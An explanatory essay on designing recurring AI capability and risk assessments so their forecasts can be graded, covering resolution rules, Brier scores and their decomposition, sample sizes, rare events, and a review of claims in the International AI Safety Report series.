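# Designing recurring AI assessments that learn from their own errors

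## What recurring AI assessments are and when their errors become visible

A recurring AI assessment is a report that the same body issues repeatedly on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do or on the risks it poses. A set of such reports on one subject is an assessment series, and each report in it is an edition. Governments set up some of these series to give policymakers a shared body of evidence, and universities, research groups and AI companies publish others. Most series began recently. Even a careful, well-reviewed assessment can be wrong, and readers find out only if someone later compares the old edition with what happened.

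Recurring AI assessments come in roughly five kinds. Intergovernmental panels bring scientists together to review the research for governments. The newest is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026 and covers topics from AI's technical trajectory to child safety. Academic reports gather statistics across many fields. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), for example, covers research, the economy, medicine and public opinion. Expert surveys ask specialists how probable they think some development is. The Forecasting Research Institute supplied such forecasts to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) for the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

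Capability measurements apply the same tests to successive AI systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with hacking tasks and reports the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In company risk reports, developers describe the dangers of their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more powerful systems.

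| Kind | Example | Publisher | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental scientific report | Preliminary Report | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly; the next is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027 |
| Academic report | AI Index | Stanford HAI | Yearly; ninth edition in 2026 |
| Expert survey | Forecasts of AI capabilities | Forecasting Research Institute | New in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* |
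| Capability measurement | Length of cyber tasks that AI completes | AISI | Irregular; estimates from November 2025, February 2026 and later in 2026 |
| Company risk report | Risk Report | Anthropic | Every three to six months |

Some series run much more slowly than these. AI100, a Stanford study planned to last a century, returns to its standing questions every five years. Stanford HAI (2026) announced that the study's third report, with twelve of those questions, was due in November 2026. Fixed questions make comparison easy, but a mistake can go uncorrected for five years. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even a yearly edition falls behind, and introduced the first of two interim updates to the 2025 report.

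### Four kinds of statement

These reports mix kinds of statements that go wrong in different ways. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on AI capabilities by 2030 contains all four kinds within a few pages.

They report that AI systems succeed about 80% of the time at well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes. This finding describes the present as of late 2025, since they used evidence published before December of that year. It is an error if it was untrue then, for example because the tests were faulty or someone misread the underlying study. If AI systems can now complete tasks that take an expert a week, the finding is out of date but still correct about late 2025.

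A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that can turn out wrong by a stated date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. What would an error look like here? A forecast of 0% or 100% can fail outright. A 50% forecast can't, whatever happens. It can only be wrong in company: if someone gives 50% to a hundred events and ninety of them happen, the 50% was too low. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration, and measures such as the Brier score put a number on how far forecasts miss. (There is also a humbler problem. "By 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last, and AI moves a long way in twelve months.)

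A conditional projection states what will happen if named assumptions hold. Bengio and colleagues write that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, and that if this continues, systems could do tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The arithmetic is correct. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, two years of seven-month doublings multiply the length by 2^(24/7), or about 11, giving roughly five and a half hours. Strictly, a conditional projection can be wrong only in this step from assumption to result, so if the trend breaks, the projection no longer applies but has not been shown false.

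The trend ran faster than the projection assumed. AISI, using data from the research group METR, puts the doubling time since late 2024 at about 4.2 months, rather than the assumed seven. Anyone who read the projection as a forecast therefore expected slower progress than occurred. The projection was explicitly conditional, so the faster trend does not make it wrong, but a critic can still ask whether seven months was a sensible assumption to put in front of policymakers.

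Scenarios are accounts of how things might go, with no probabilities attached. The chapter has four from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the OECD's analysis treats all four as plausible. No single outcome refutes a scenario. A set of scenarios is wrong if one of them contradicts itself, if one described as plausible was never possible, or if the actual future falls outside the whole set. Since this set runs from stagnation to systems that match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks, almost any future would fall within it. That breadth helps with contingency planning but makes the set close to worthless as a record of anyone's judgement.

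### Three conditions for finding an error

An error in an assessment can be found later only if the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, the later measurement is comparable with the original, and the series records what changed between editions. Two assessments from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) show how easily even analysts who write to a strict house style can fail to meet these conditions.

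In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British intelligence analysts, keeps a scale that assigns numerical probabilities to such phrases. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) puts "almost certain" at about 95% or more. In its general standards, PHIA (2025) also asks for falsifiable judgements with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

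The NCSC's sentence has all three of those ingredients but is still nearly impossible to grade, because the NCSC gave no starting count of attacks and no way to separate AI's contribution from everything else that drives crime. Near the end of the assessment, it added that increases in volume, complexity and impact "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". On that reading, a rise from any cause would count as confirmation. The sentence lacks a resolution rule, meaning a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true.

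A definite claim is also no help if nobody can repeat the measurement. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per cyber task so that it can compare results over time, and accepts that the limit understates what the models can do. The NCSC's forecasts have no such fixed measure. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, which on PHIA's scale means about 25–35%.

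Since then an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, has completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. In December 2026 two OpenAI models passed a test that Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes as a simulation of the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The NCSC itself now writes of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). On a strict reading, none of this counts against "unlikely", because the network in AISI's 32-step test was undefended and the attacker started inside it. On a looser reading of "development", some of it might, and the 2025 wording doesn't settle which reading applies.

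The NCSC did not explain an apparent change between its two editions. The closest 2025 counterpart to the 2024 judgement is that AI use will "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of cyber intrusions to 2027. "Highly likely" means 80–90%, so the probability seems to have fallen. The analysts may have become less sure, or the lower figure may reflect an extra claim in the same sentence, that the increase will come from better versions of existing techniques and not from new ones. A third possibility is that "intrusions" is narrower than "attacks". Under PHIA's standards, analysts should state how their key judgements compare with those already published, but the NCSC wrote only that the new assessment "builds on" the old one.

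Anthropic handles this better on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page, which dates each version and describes the changes. In April 2026, it reworded a threshold about AI compressing two years of progress into one. It explained that the old wording was ambiguous and said which meaning it had intended.

### Rewriting one sentence until someone can grade it

Suppose an edition dated November 2025 contained this invented sentence:

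> AI cyber risk is likely to grow.

A forecast that risk is "likely" to "grow" is hard to prove wrong. "Risk" might mean the number of attacks, the damage they do or the skill of the AI systems. "Grow" could mean an increase of 1% or a tenfold increase, and the forecast gives no date. Only "likely" has a usable meaning, and only if the authors follow a scale such as PHIA's, where it means about 55–75%.

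The first repair is to pick a quantity that somebody measures:

> Over the next year, AI systems will likely become able to complete longer cyber tasks on their own.

AISI tracks this as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It puts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes for 80% success. But a forecast of anything above 16 minutes would be too easy. The useful threshold is one that reasonable people would argue about, and AISI's own figures suggest where to find it. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months; by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Twelve months of growth at the slower rate multiplies 16 minutes by 2^(12/8), or 2.8, and gives about 45 minutes. At the faster rate the factor is 5.9 and the result about 94 minutes. One hour falls between them:

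> There is a 65% probability that, by 30 November 2026, at least one AI model will have an 80% time horizon of one hour or more on AISI's narrow cyber suite, by AISI's published estimate, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The baseline is Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. If AISI replaces the suite, the forecast stands only if AISI has run the same models on both versions and published the comparison. The forecast is void if AISI publishes no result.

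A stranger could grade that forecast. Running the same models on the old and new suites is a bridging comparison, which separates a change of method from a change in the world. The forecast includes that clause because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the best models already complete nearly all the long ones. On six tasks estimated at more than eight hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five, and Mythos Preview did so on all six. The one-hour forecast would therefore have come true comfortably, but this suite could not have settled a forecast about a 40-hour horizon.

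However, the rewriting changed the sentence from a claim about risk to one about performance on a test. AISI warns that its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. An assessor who cares about damage would also need to forecast incidents or losses, and to write an argument connecting those forecasts to the broad judgement.

### Four sources of error

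Suppose the forecast had instead been that the horizon would stay under an hour. It would have been wrong, but knowing only that isn't enough to work out what to fix.

Their facts may have been wrong. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, so the 16-minute baseline could be mistaken. Or the facts may have been right and an assumption wrong, most obviously the assumption that the 8-month doubling would last. A third possibility is faulty reasoning. An analyst who treats twelve months of 8-month doublings as 1.5-fold growth, rather than 1.5 doublings, will get 24 minutes instead of 45 from the same facts and assumptions.

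A badly chosen question is the worst of the four because grading doesn't expose it. Forecasts of the time horizon could be accurate to the minute, giving the assessment an excellent record, and still help no one if the damage depended mostly on something else, such as how quickly organisations install security fixes. The NCSC's 2025 assessment gives considerable weight to the race between fixing flaws and exploiting them, noting that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk to days.

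Errors can also cancel each other out. A baseline that is too high and a growth rate that is too low may produce the right number, so correct forecasts deserve some of the same scrutiny as wrong ones. That scrutiny is only possible if the analysts recorded their assumptions at the time. In 2024, the NCSC stated its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years assessed, and said this should be kept under review. The assumption is absent from the 2025 edition, in which the NCSC warns that technical surprise is likely. Readers can't tell whether the analysts had found the assumption false, doubtful or merely unnecessary.

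Assessors can update every edition of a series without learning anything about their own reliability. They can update by finding out what is true now, but to learn how far to trust themselves, they need to find out how large their last error was, in which direction, and whether they still have the habit that caused it.

A team could measure the current doubling time correctly each year, forecast that it will hold, and be too low every time because progress keeps speeding up. It could repeat this mistake for ten editions while correctly updating the figures in each one. Anyone who compared the old forecasts with the outcomes would probably notice the pattern by the third or fourth edition.

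Memory is a poor substitute for comparing an old forecast with what happened. Bengio and colleagues observe that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier soon become footnotes in product updates, which makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast AI is improving. Authors are as prone to this as their readers. By the time they start the next edition, last year's surprise feels like something they always expected, and they can only find out otherwise by rereading the old forecast in its original wording.

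## How forecast errors are scored and how many forecasts are needed

Forecasters can reread an old forecast to see whether it was wrong. To find out whether they tend to make errors, they need many forecasts and a rule for adding up the errors. Meteorologists, who can check their forecasts against the weather every day, developed much of the standard method.

Calibration is easier to check. Forecasts that give an event probability P are well calibrated if o/n is close to P, where n is the number of those forecasts and o is the number of those events that happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 US Weather Bureau rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts were informative, but they overstated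 the chance of rain.

Brier also proposed the score that now has his name. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the gap and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

A perfect record scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 because it counts rain and no-rain separately. If an edition contains five forecasts at 80% and four come true, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.80/5 = 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

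Because the gaps are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove in *Foresight Arena* that if the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If the score averaged the unsquared gaps instead, a forecaster who believed 80% would do best by saying 100%.

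A badly designed prize can also lead forecasters to misreport their probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes World Cup prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York, where players just behind the leader had a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities in the last few matches. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament, submitted more cautious probabilities than he believed. An assessment body that promised its funders a score below some target would tempt its authors in the same ways.

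### Choosing something to beat

A score of 0.16 means little without a baseline forecast, a simple rule applied to the same questions. The skill score measures how much of the baseline's error the authors removed:

skill score = 1 − (authors' score / baseline's score)

Compared with always saying 50%, the five forecasts have a skill score of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A score of zero would mean they were no better than that rule, and a negative score would mean they were worse.

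That 0.36 overstates the forecasters' skill. Four of the five events happened, and someone who knew only that proportion and forecast 80% for every event would also have scored 0.16. Against that baseline, the forecasts show no skill. Nobody knows the exact proportion beforehand, but earlier editions may give a decent estimate.

When there is a trend, even the historical average is too easy to beat. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert compared forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 with two baselines, using a relative of the Brier score that works for quantities. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, against 0.22 for the historical distribution, which gives a skill score of about 0.37. A rule based mainly on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, which reduces the skill score to about 0.23. AI capabilities have a much steeper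 trend than European summer temperatures, so the sensible baseline for the previous section's forecast of cyber time horizons is "the recent doubling time continues". The authors should name this baseline before the results arrive, so that they can't choose a weaker one afterwards.

Many readers see only a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, and never a skill score. The annual *State of AI Report* sums up its own record this way. Hit rates reward safe claims. If forecasters make ten predictions like "some company will release a better coding model next year", each of which everyone considers about 97% likely, they will probably get all ten right but tell readers nothing. If they instead give a 50% chance to each of ten events that the baseline puts at 20%, and five happen, their hit rate of 50% looks mediocre, but their Brier score is 0.25 against the baseline's 0.34, a skill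 score of about 0.26.

Raw scores are no better for comparing one edition with the next. A forecaster who says 10% every day in a place where it rains one day in ten will score 0.09, while one who says 50% every day where it rains every second day will score 0.25. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, and rescaling them doesn't fully solve the problem. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that among seven AI models answering the same forecasting questions, 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores came from which question it was and 0.5% from which model answered. Seven models are too few to take the second figure literally. Still, if an assessment's score improves from 0.20 to 0.15 between editions, the first explanation to check is that the questions were easier.

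### Taking a Brier score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that a Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability. In group k there are n_k forecasts at probability P_k, and a share f_k of them come true; f is the share that come true overall. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (P_k − f_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − f)²
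- uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

"Reliability" is an unfortunate name, since a low figure is good. It measures the calibration error. Resolution measures how well the authors separated events that happened from events that didn't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Three invented records show the difference:

| Record | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
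| Five forecasts at 80%, four come true | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Five at 80%, four come true; five at 20%, one comes true | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The same ten events, with forecasts of 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

The top two records have the same score, but an editor should much prefer the second. Its forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones fairly well, on questions that were as open as a coin toss, whereas the forecasts in the first record gave every event the same probability.

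The error in the third record is easy to fix. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in score the authors would have made by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it. Here they would have said 80% wherever they said 95%, and 20% wherever they said 5%. Resolution is harder to improve because, as Zhu and Ebert point out, statistical correction can fix reliability but can't add resolution. Adding resolution takes better evidence or a better understanding of the subject. If only the uncertainty term has changed since the last edition, the mix of questions has changed and the authors shouldn't be blamed or praised for the difference.

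These terms are misleading when there are few forecasts. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard calculation overestimates the calibration error in finite samples. Luck alone can produce an apparent error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five forecasts at 80% will see exactly four come true only 41% of the time, and will appear miscalibrated the other 59%.

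### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose the authors call events 80% likely when the true probability is 60%. They are seriously overconfident, but ten forecasts may not reveal it. With ten forecasts, the standard error of the observed hit rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 points. About one time in six, eight or more of the ten events will happen, and the authors will look well calibrated or even too cautious.

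A formula for checking defect rates in factories gives the number required. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leads to:

N = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.2]² ≈ 36

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault if it exists. Correcting for forecasts coming in whole numbers raises the number needed from 36 to 41. If the events happen 70% of the time instead of 60%, the number needed rises from 36 to about 137. Only forecasts at the 80% level count towards these totals. A yearly assessment with six such forecasts per edition would need six years to collect 36.

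It would also need the outcomes to be independent, which is a lot to ask of forecasts about AI. If progress speeds up, forecasts about coding, hacking and mathematics may all go wrong together. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview households in the same village, because neighbours resemble one another. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the standard adjustment. If every pair among n outcomes has correlation r, then:

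effective number of forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 36 forecasts carry as much information as 36/4.5 = 8 independent ones. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation barely helps, since 1,000 would be equivalent to 9.9 independent ones and the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10.

Covering more subjects helps a great deal, though. If the 36 forecasts cover twelve unrelated subjects, three to a subject, and the correlation of 0.1 exists only within each subject, the effective number of forecasts is 30. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and a series would have to estimate its own correlation from several editions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) also calls for questions that are as uncorrelated as possible, so that one lucky guess about a shared cause doesn't improve the score on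 many questions. Asking the same question every year can also introduce correlation over time. Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, showed that such correlation makes uncorrected confidence intervals too narrow, and that the effect grows as forecasts become more accurate and events rarer.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly better one takes even more data. A 10-point error in a probability adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while luck on a single question can easily move the score by ten times as much. MacKay calculates that, on questions near 50%, a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 points off has a 16% chance over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400, of beating one who knows the true probabilities. He won his own 64-match forecasting tournament by 0.002 and concludes that he was probably lucky. Nechepurenko and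 Shuvalov estimate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 forecasts, and that an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

Few AI assessments will include hundreds of independent forecasts, but authors can still learn from a small series if they forecast quantities. When they state a median, the outcome should be above it half the time. Eight outcomes in a row above the median would happen by luck only once in 256 times, so a consistent tendency to underestimate progress can show up long before a fault in calibration does. The eight forecasts should cover successive years, with each result known before the authors make the next forecast, because eight forecasts about the same year could all miss for one reason.

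### Rare catastrophes

All of this works best for events that are neither rare nor nearly certain. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) noted that the forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies used questions that experts placed between 10% and 90%. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had dismissed such tournaments as a guide to extreme risks. They conceded that their methods' power to improve judgement probably falls towards zero as events become rarer. But they argued that governments can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so they have to set priorities, and any priority rests on a probability, stated or not. That seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to check those probabilities.

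If two forecasters put the yearly chance of some AI-enabled disaster at 1% and 0.1%, the evidence after fifty years without one favours the second by only about 1.6 to 1. The Brier score also gives them little incentive to choose the right figure. If 1% is correct, forecasting 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00008 a year. Even for infrequent events that are not this rare, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that showing skill takes a few hundred forecasts.

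People usually start grading forecasts after a disaster. If they grade only then, they will end up promoting people who always predict disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an alarmist one that added 2.5 to every prediction. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the alarmist one. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the alarmist forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

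One remedy is to give extreme outcomes extra weight in the scoring rule, fix the weights beforehand and score the years without extremes too. Lerch and colleagues recommend this for probability forecasts, and *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) extends the idea to single-number forecasts. Another remedy is to penalize forecasters heavily for giving a very low chance to an event that then happens. Under a pay scheme that MacKay describes for earthquake forecasters, raising the stated chance from one in a million to one in ten costs almost a tenth of the usual fee. If the earthquake comes, the higher forecast reduces the further penalty from 13.8 (the logarithm of a million) to 2.3 (the logarithm of ten). These rules give forecasters better incentives, but they don't increase the number of earthquakes to learn from.

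For an AI assessment, I would put more weight on early-warning indicators. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes them as a scorable substitute.

Good indicators correlate strongly with the disaster and weakly with one another, and they resolve within a year or two. For AI-enabled cyber attacks, they might include how quickly criminals exploit newly published flaws, or how many attacks run for hours without human direction. A good record on such indicators shows that the authors understand what leads up to a disaster, but not that their estimate for the disaster itself is right, because the link between the indicators and the disaster is still a matter of argument.

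Karger and colleagues also suggest reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of proven forecasters try to predict each other's median answer. This gives feedback within days on questions that may take decades to resolve, but teams that share the same mistake can still score well. Estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable to begin with. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people mostly treat very small chances as zero, but exaggerate them when asked to think about them.

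### Projections whose conditions never held

If an edition projects that incidents will double provided no new regulation passes, and regulation passes, nobody can score the projection, so it should be marked void. Authors could avoid being scored on wrong projections by attaching enough conditions, so a series should publish the number of void projections beside its scores. Grading only the projections whose conditions held can also bias the scores. Governments may be more likely to leave AI unregulated in years when little goes wrong, in which case the "no regulation" projections that get graded come from unusually calm years.

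The best remedy has two parts. Authors can give a probability that the condition will hold, which can be scored like any other forecast. Later, someone can rerun the original calculation with what actually happened, as climate scientists rerun old projections with actual emissions. For example, replacing the assumed doubling time with the observed one in Bengio and colleagues' projection for software tasks raises the result for the end of 2027 from five and a half hours to about 26. The gap can only come from the assumed doubling time, since the rest of the calculation is multiplication.

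Rerunning a more complicated model can test the reasoning as well, if the authors kept the model and its inputs. A rerun can't test whether the model's predictions would have been correct under conditions that never occurred.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

Suppose an assessment gives a 70% chance that attackers will use AI to shut down a large hospital network within a year. Hospitals read it and fix their systems, and no shutdown happens. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, even though it may have been the most useful sentence in the edition. Rewarding authors strictly by Brier score would encourage them to withhold such warnings, or to predict how hospitals will respond and publish a reassuring 10%.

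Splitting the warning into three forecasts helps. The authors could give a 70% chance of a shutdown if hospitals do nothing, a 10% chance if most of them install specified fixes within three months, and a separate probability that most will install them. If the hospitals act and no shutdown follows, the authors can score the 10% forecast and the forecast of action. They can't score the 70% forecast, which was the actual warning, because its condition wasn't met.

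To test that figure, the assessors need to look for places where people didn't act. They can use hospitals that ignored the advice as a comparison, although these may differ in other ways, such as having less money or older equipment. If officials can contact only some hospitals each month, they could choose the order at random and compare those warned early with those still waiting. This gives much stronger evidence, but it works only when there are many separate targets and the threat is already active. It doesn't work for a single worldwide danger, because everyone hears the warning at once.

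A forecast that nobody reads can't change what happens, so keeping forecasts secret would remove the problem. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark, each forecaster publishes a coded fingerprint of a prediction before the deadline and reveals the prediction afterwards, so nobody can alter it in between. An assessment could seal its less urgent forecasts this way so that readers' reactions distort its record less, but sealing a forecast of a serious danger would defeat its purpose, which is to warn people.

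So some warnings will stay ungraded, and the people who issued them will be tempted to claim success every year the predicted harm doesn't happen. The best protection is to write down, when issuing a warning, what would show that it was wrong rather than heeded. For the hospital warning, that evidence might be a year in which most hospitals fixed nothing and attackers tried the predicted method but failed.

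## What scientific reports on AI say about their earlier editions

A scoring rule helps only if someone rereads the old edition. The *International AI Safety Report* is a good series to reread because its five texts were published within 21 months and cover many of the same subjects. Each new text lists what has changed in AI since the last one but rarely mentions whether the last one was right.

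The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series. It began in May 2024 with an interim report by 75 experts, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. In it, Bengio noted better scores on programming and science tests since the interim report, and some editorial changes, such as a new discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) supplemented it in October with a review of capabilities and risks, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards in November. The second full edition, published in February 2026, opens with a page of key developments and has an "Updates" passage in each section.

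Nearly all of this is news about AI. A typical entry reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A minister needs to know that, but the entry leaves out what the authors had expected, so it gives her no reason to trust the authors more or less than before.

### One admission and one grade

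The frankest admission of error comes from Bengio, in a note at the front of the January 2025 edition. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, before the edition was published. Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that he and many other experts had until recently believed was beyond AI. He also told readers to bear the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments, and footnotes beside several key findings refer back to the note. This is good practice, though he was correcting his own expectation rather than a claim in an earlier edition.

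The clearest assessment of an earlier edition is in the February 2026 chapter on capabilities by 2030, where Bengio and colleagues write that developments "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories outlined in that Report". As evidence, they cite more capable and cheaper systems, better agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and huge investments in data centres.

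Readers can learn only a little from that grade. In January 2025 Bengio had written that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that the evidence supported each of the three. Because he included every speed and gave no probabilities, one of them was bound to fit. Readers can infer from the grade that the slow path didn't happen, but neither edition sets a threshold between "rapid" and "extremely rapid", so they can't check whether 2025 belonged in the top category.

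Bengio and colleagues had figures that would have supported a sharper verdict. In October 2025, they reported that the length of tasks AI systems complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is at least a 6.7-fold increase, or a doubling about every 4.4 months. Four months later, they based their projection for software tasks on a slower seven-month doubling, averaged over six years. The long average is defensible, since a single year's growth depends heavily on which two models mark its ends. But printing the October pace beside it would have shown readers that the recent trend was faster.

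### Six claims from January 2025

The January 2025 edition does contain claims that a later reader can check, at least in principle. Here are six of them.

| Claim in January 2025 | What happened | Did a later edition return to it? |
|---|---|---|
| If trends continue, developers will train models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 | Falls due on 31 December 2026; the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by late 2025 | No; the 2026 edition has new projections for 2030 instead |
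| Capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly | Progress was fast on many tests, but no outcome could have contradicted the claim | Yes, as "largely" consistent with rapid progress |
| Training algorithms will become roughly 27 times more efficient by the end of 2026 | Unclear; the yearly range in the 2026 edition implies anything from 8 to 216 times | Only the yearly rate, now with a wide range |
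| AI will use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026 | Needs full-year figures that separate AI from other computing | No; environmental impacts are now out of scope |
| Letting models compute for longer when they answer may bring further advances | It did, and such models became standard within a year | Yes, as one of the developments consistent with the 2025 edition |
| AI agents did about as well as human engineers on AI research tasks that take eight hours | Humans did better at eight hours, according to a chart in the same edition | The 2026 edition has the right version, without comment |

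The claim about compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model, went through several versions. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that if recent trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with "roughly 100x more training compute than 2023's most compute-intensive models". The May 2024 version gave a range of 40 to 100 times. Both versions used a growth rate of about fourfold a year, so the evidence had apparently not changed, but the later one dropped the lower end of the range. At that rate, compute grows 64-fold in three years and 100-fold in about 3.3, so the result depends on when in 2023 the count begins.

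| Quantity | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | About 4 times a year | About 4 times a year | About 5 times a year |
| Compute by the end of 2026, against 2023's largest models | 40 to 100 times | Roughly 100 times | Not given |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 3 times a year | About 3 times a year | 2 to 6 times a year |
| Efficiency gain by the end of 2026 | 3 to 20 times | Roughly 27 times | Not given |

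The efficiency figures changed even more. The January 2025 edition gave a single figure of 27 (a threefold improvement each year for three years), which was above the whole range given eight months earlier. The February 2026 edition gave a range again, and a wider one. Bengio and colleagues explain that studies suggest an improvement of about threefold a year but can't exclude anything between twofold and sixfold. The new range reflects the evidence more honestly than the single figure did, and it would have been more useful still with a sentence admitting that the earlier figure had been too precise.

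The compute claim will be hard to settle even after 31 December. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and Bengio warns that estimates for such models may be off by a factor of five. An estimated ratio of 100 could therefore mean a true ratio of 20 or 500. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would make the threshold about 2 × 10²⁷. The baseline is also somewhat unclear, because Bengio compares future models with the most compute-intensive models of 2023 in his summary but with GPT-4 alone in the chapter. These baselines differ if anyone trained a larger model that year, and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, may have been larger.

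Rerunning the old projection with the newer growth rate of fivefold a year raises the three-year result from 64 to 125. So if the claim fails because compute grew faster than expected, the error was in the assumed growth rate, not the arithmetic. The 2026 edition doesn't include this rerun. Instead, it gives two figures for 2030. According to the chapter summary, the compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by then. A couple of pages later, theSAME projection is that it could reach roughly 3,000 times today's level if the trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so the figures may have different starting dates, or only one may account for obstacles to growth. Neither figure comes with an explanation of the difference. Anyone who grades "the 2030 projection" will have to choose between two numbers that differ by a factor of 24.

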